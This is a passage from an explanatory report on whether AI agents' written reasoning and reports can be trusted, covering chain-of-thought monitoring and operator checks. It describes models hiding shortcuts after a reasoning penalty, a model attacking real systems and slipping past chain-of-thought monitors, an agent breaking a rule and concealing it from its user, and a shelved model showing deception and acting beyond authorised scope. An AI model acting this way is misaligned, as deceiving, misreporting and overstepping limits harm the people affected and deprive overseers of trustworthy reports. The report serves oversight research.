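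In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though two small runs cannot show how strong the effect would be in a larger model. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same incentive could affect the reports that operators read. If people give low ratings to reports that admit mistakes, a model trained on those ratings can score better either by making fewer mistakes or by admitting fewer. Developers can remove the advantage of not admitting a mistake by using the files and commands to penalise the mistake itself, but only if they can detect it. When they cannot, they have a reason not to penalise honest admissions, which may be their only evidence.

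### Whether stated reasoning is the real reason

Even without such a penalty, the reasoning a model writes may not determine its actions. Anthropic revised its interpretation of the security incidents for this reason. In July 2026 it said that the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

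To test the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from points in the record. If the explanation were right, stronger signs that the situation was real should have made the model attack less. They made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places in the original record, it had responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether or not the situation was real.

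In a similar test, Opus 4.7's written reasoning seemed to be a better guide to its behaviour. In its reasoning, the model assumed that the target was a permitted part of the exercise, and it went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Operators may therefore be able to rely on written reasoning more for some models and situations than for others.

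Asking the model about its actions afterwards was less informative. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether they could have had real consequences, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

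Anthropic nevertheless still uses written reasoning as its main source when it investigates an incident, though it calls it useful but imperfect. Such reasoning can expose things that the final answer conceals. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent based on an official tutorial from Google and Kaggle, a data-science website. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent broke an explicit rule and hid this behind an answer that gave its user no reason for suspicion. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised the rule, recognised that refusing was an acceptable alternative, and considered how to conceal what it did.

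Programs can also read models' reasoning, and can read far more of it than people can. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's chain of thought. These monitors would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Separate monitors that can block a model while it works caught the same kinds of behaviour reliably.

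Written reasoning is therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an agent writes about breaking a rule, its operator has strong grounds to intervene, but an agent whose reasoning looks innocent may have left something out or misjudged its situation. In the Google run, a reader who noticed every mention of a shortcut would have found about 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

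The chain of thought may also become less informative as models change. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written steps. Unwritten reasoning is much harder for people to inspect.

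Operators can check many reports without relying on the agent's reasoning. The software around an agent already records its commands, so another program could compare the nightly report with that record and with the files on the disk before and after the agent ran. NASA's water agent did something similar when it waited for a sensor to confirm that a valve had moved. Such a check would show that the report omits a deleted folder, but not why the agent deleted it.

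### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had intended to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, to carry out more complex tasks with less human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a new model the company shelved had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026). It did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than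 Predecessor'*).

OpenAI had described Astra as state-of-the-art at computer use, software engineering and several other kinds of work, so it was a capable model. Weak reporting is particularly serious in an agent meant to need less supervision, because its operators would see less of its work and rely more on what it tells them. The decline from one model to the next also means that operators cannot assume that an agent's reports are still trustworthy after its developer replaces the underlying model. They would need to check the new model's reports against its actions before relying on them.
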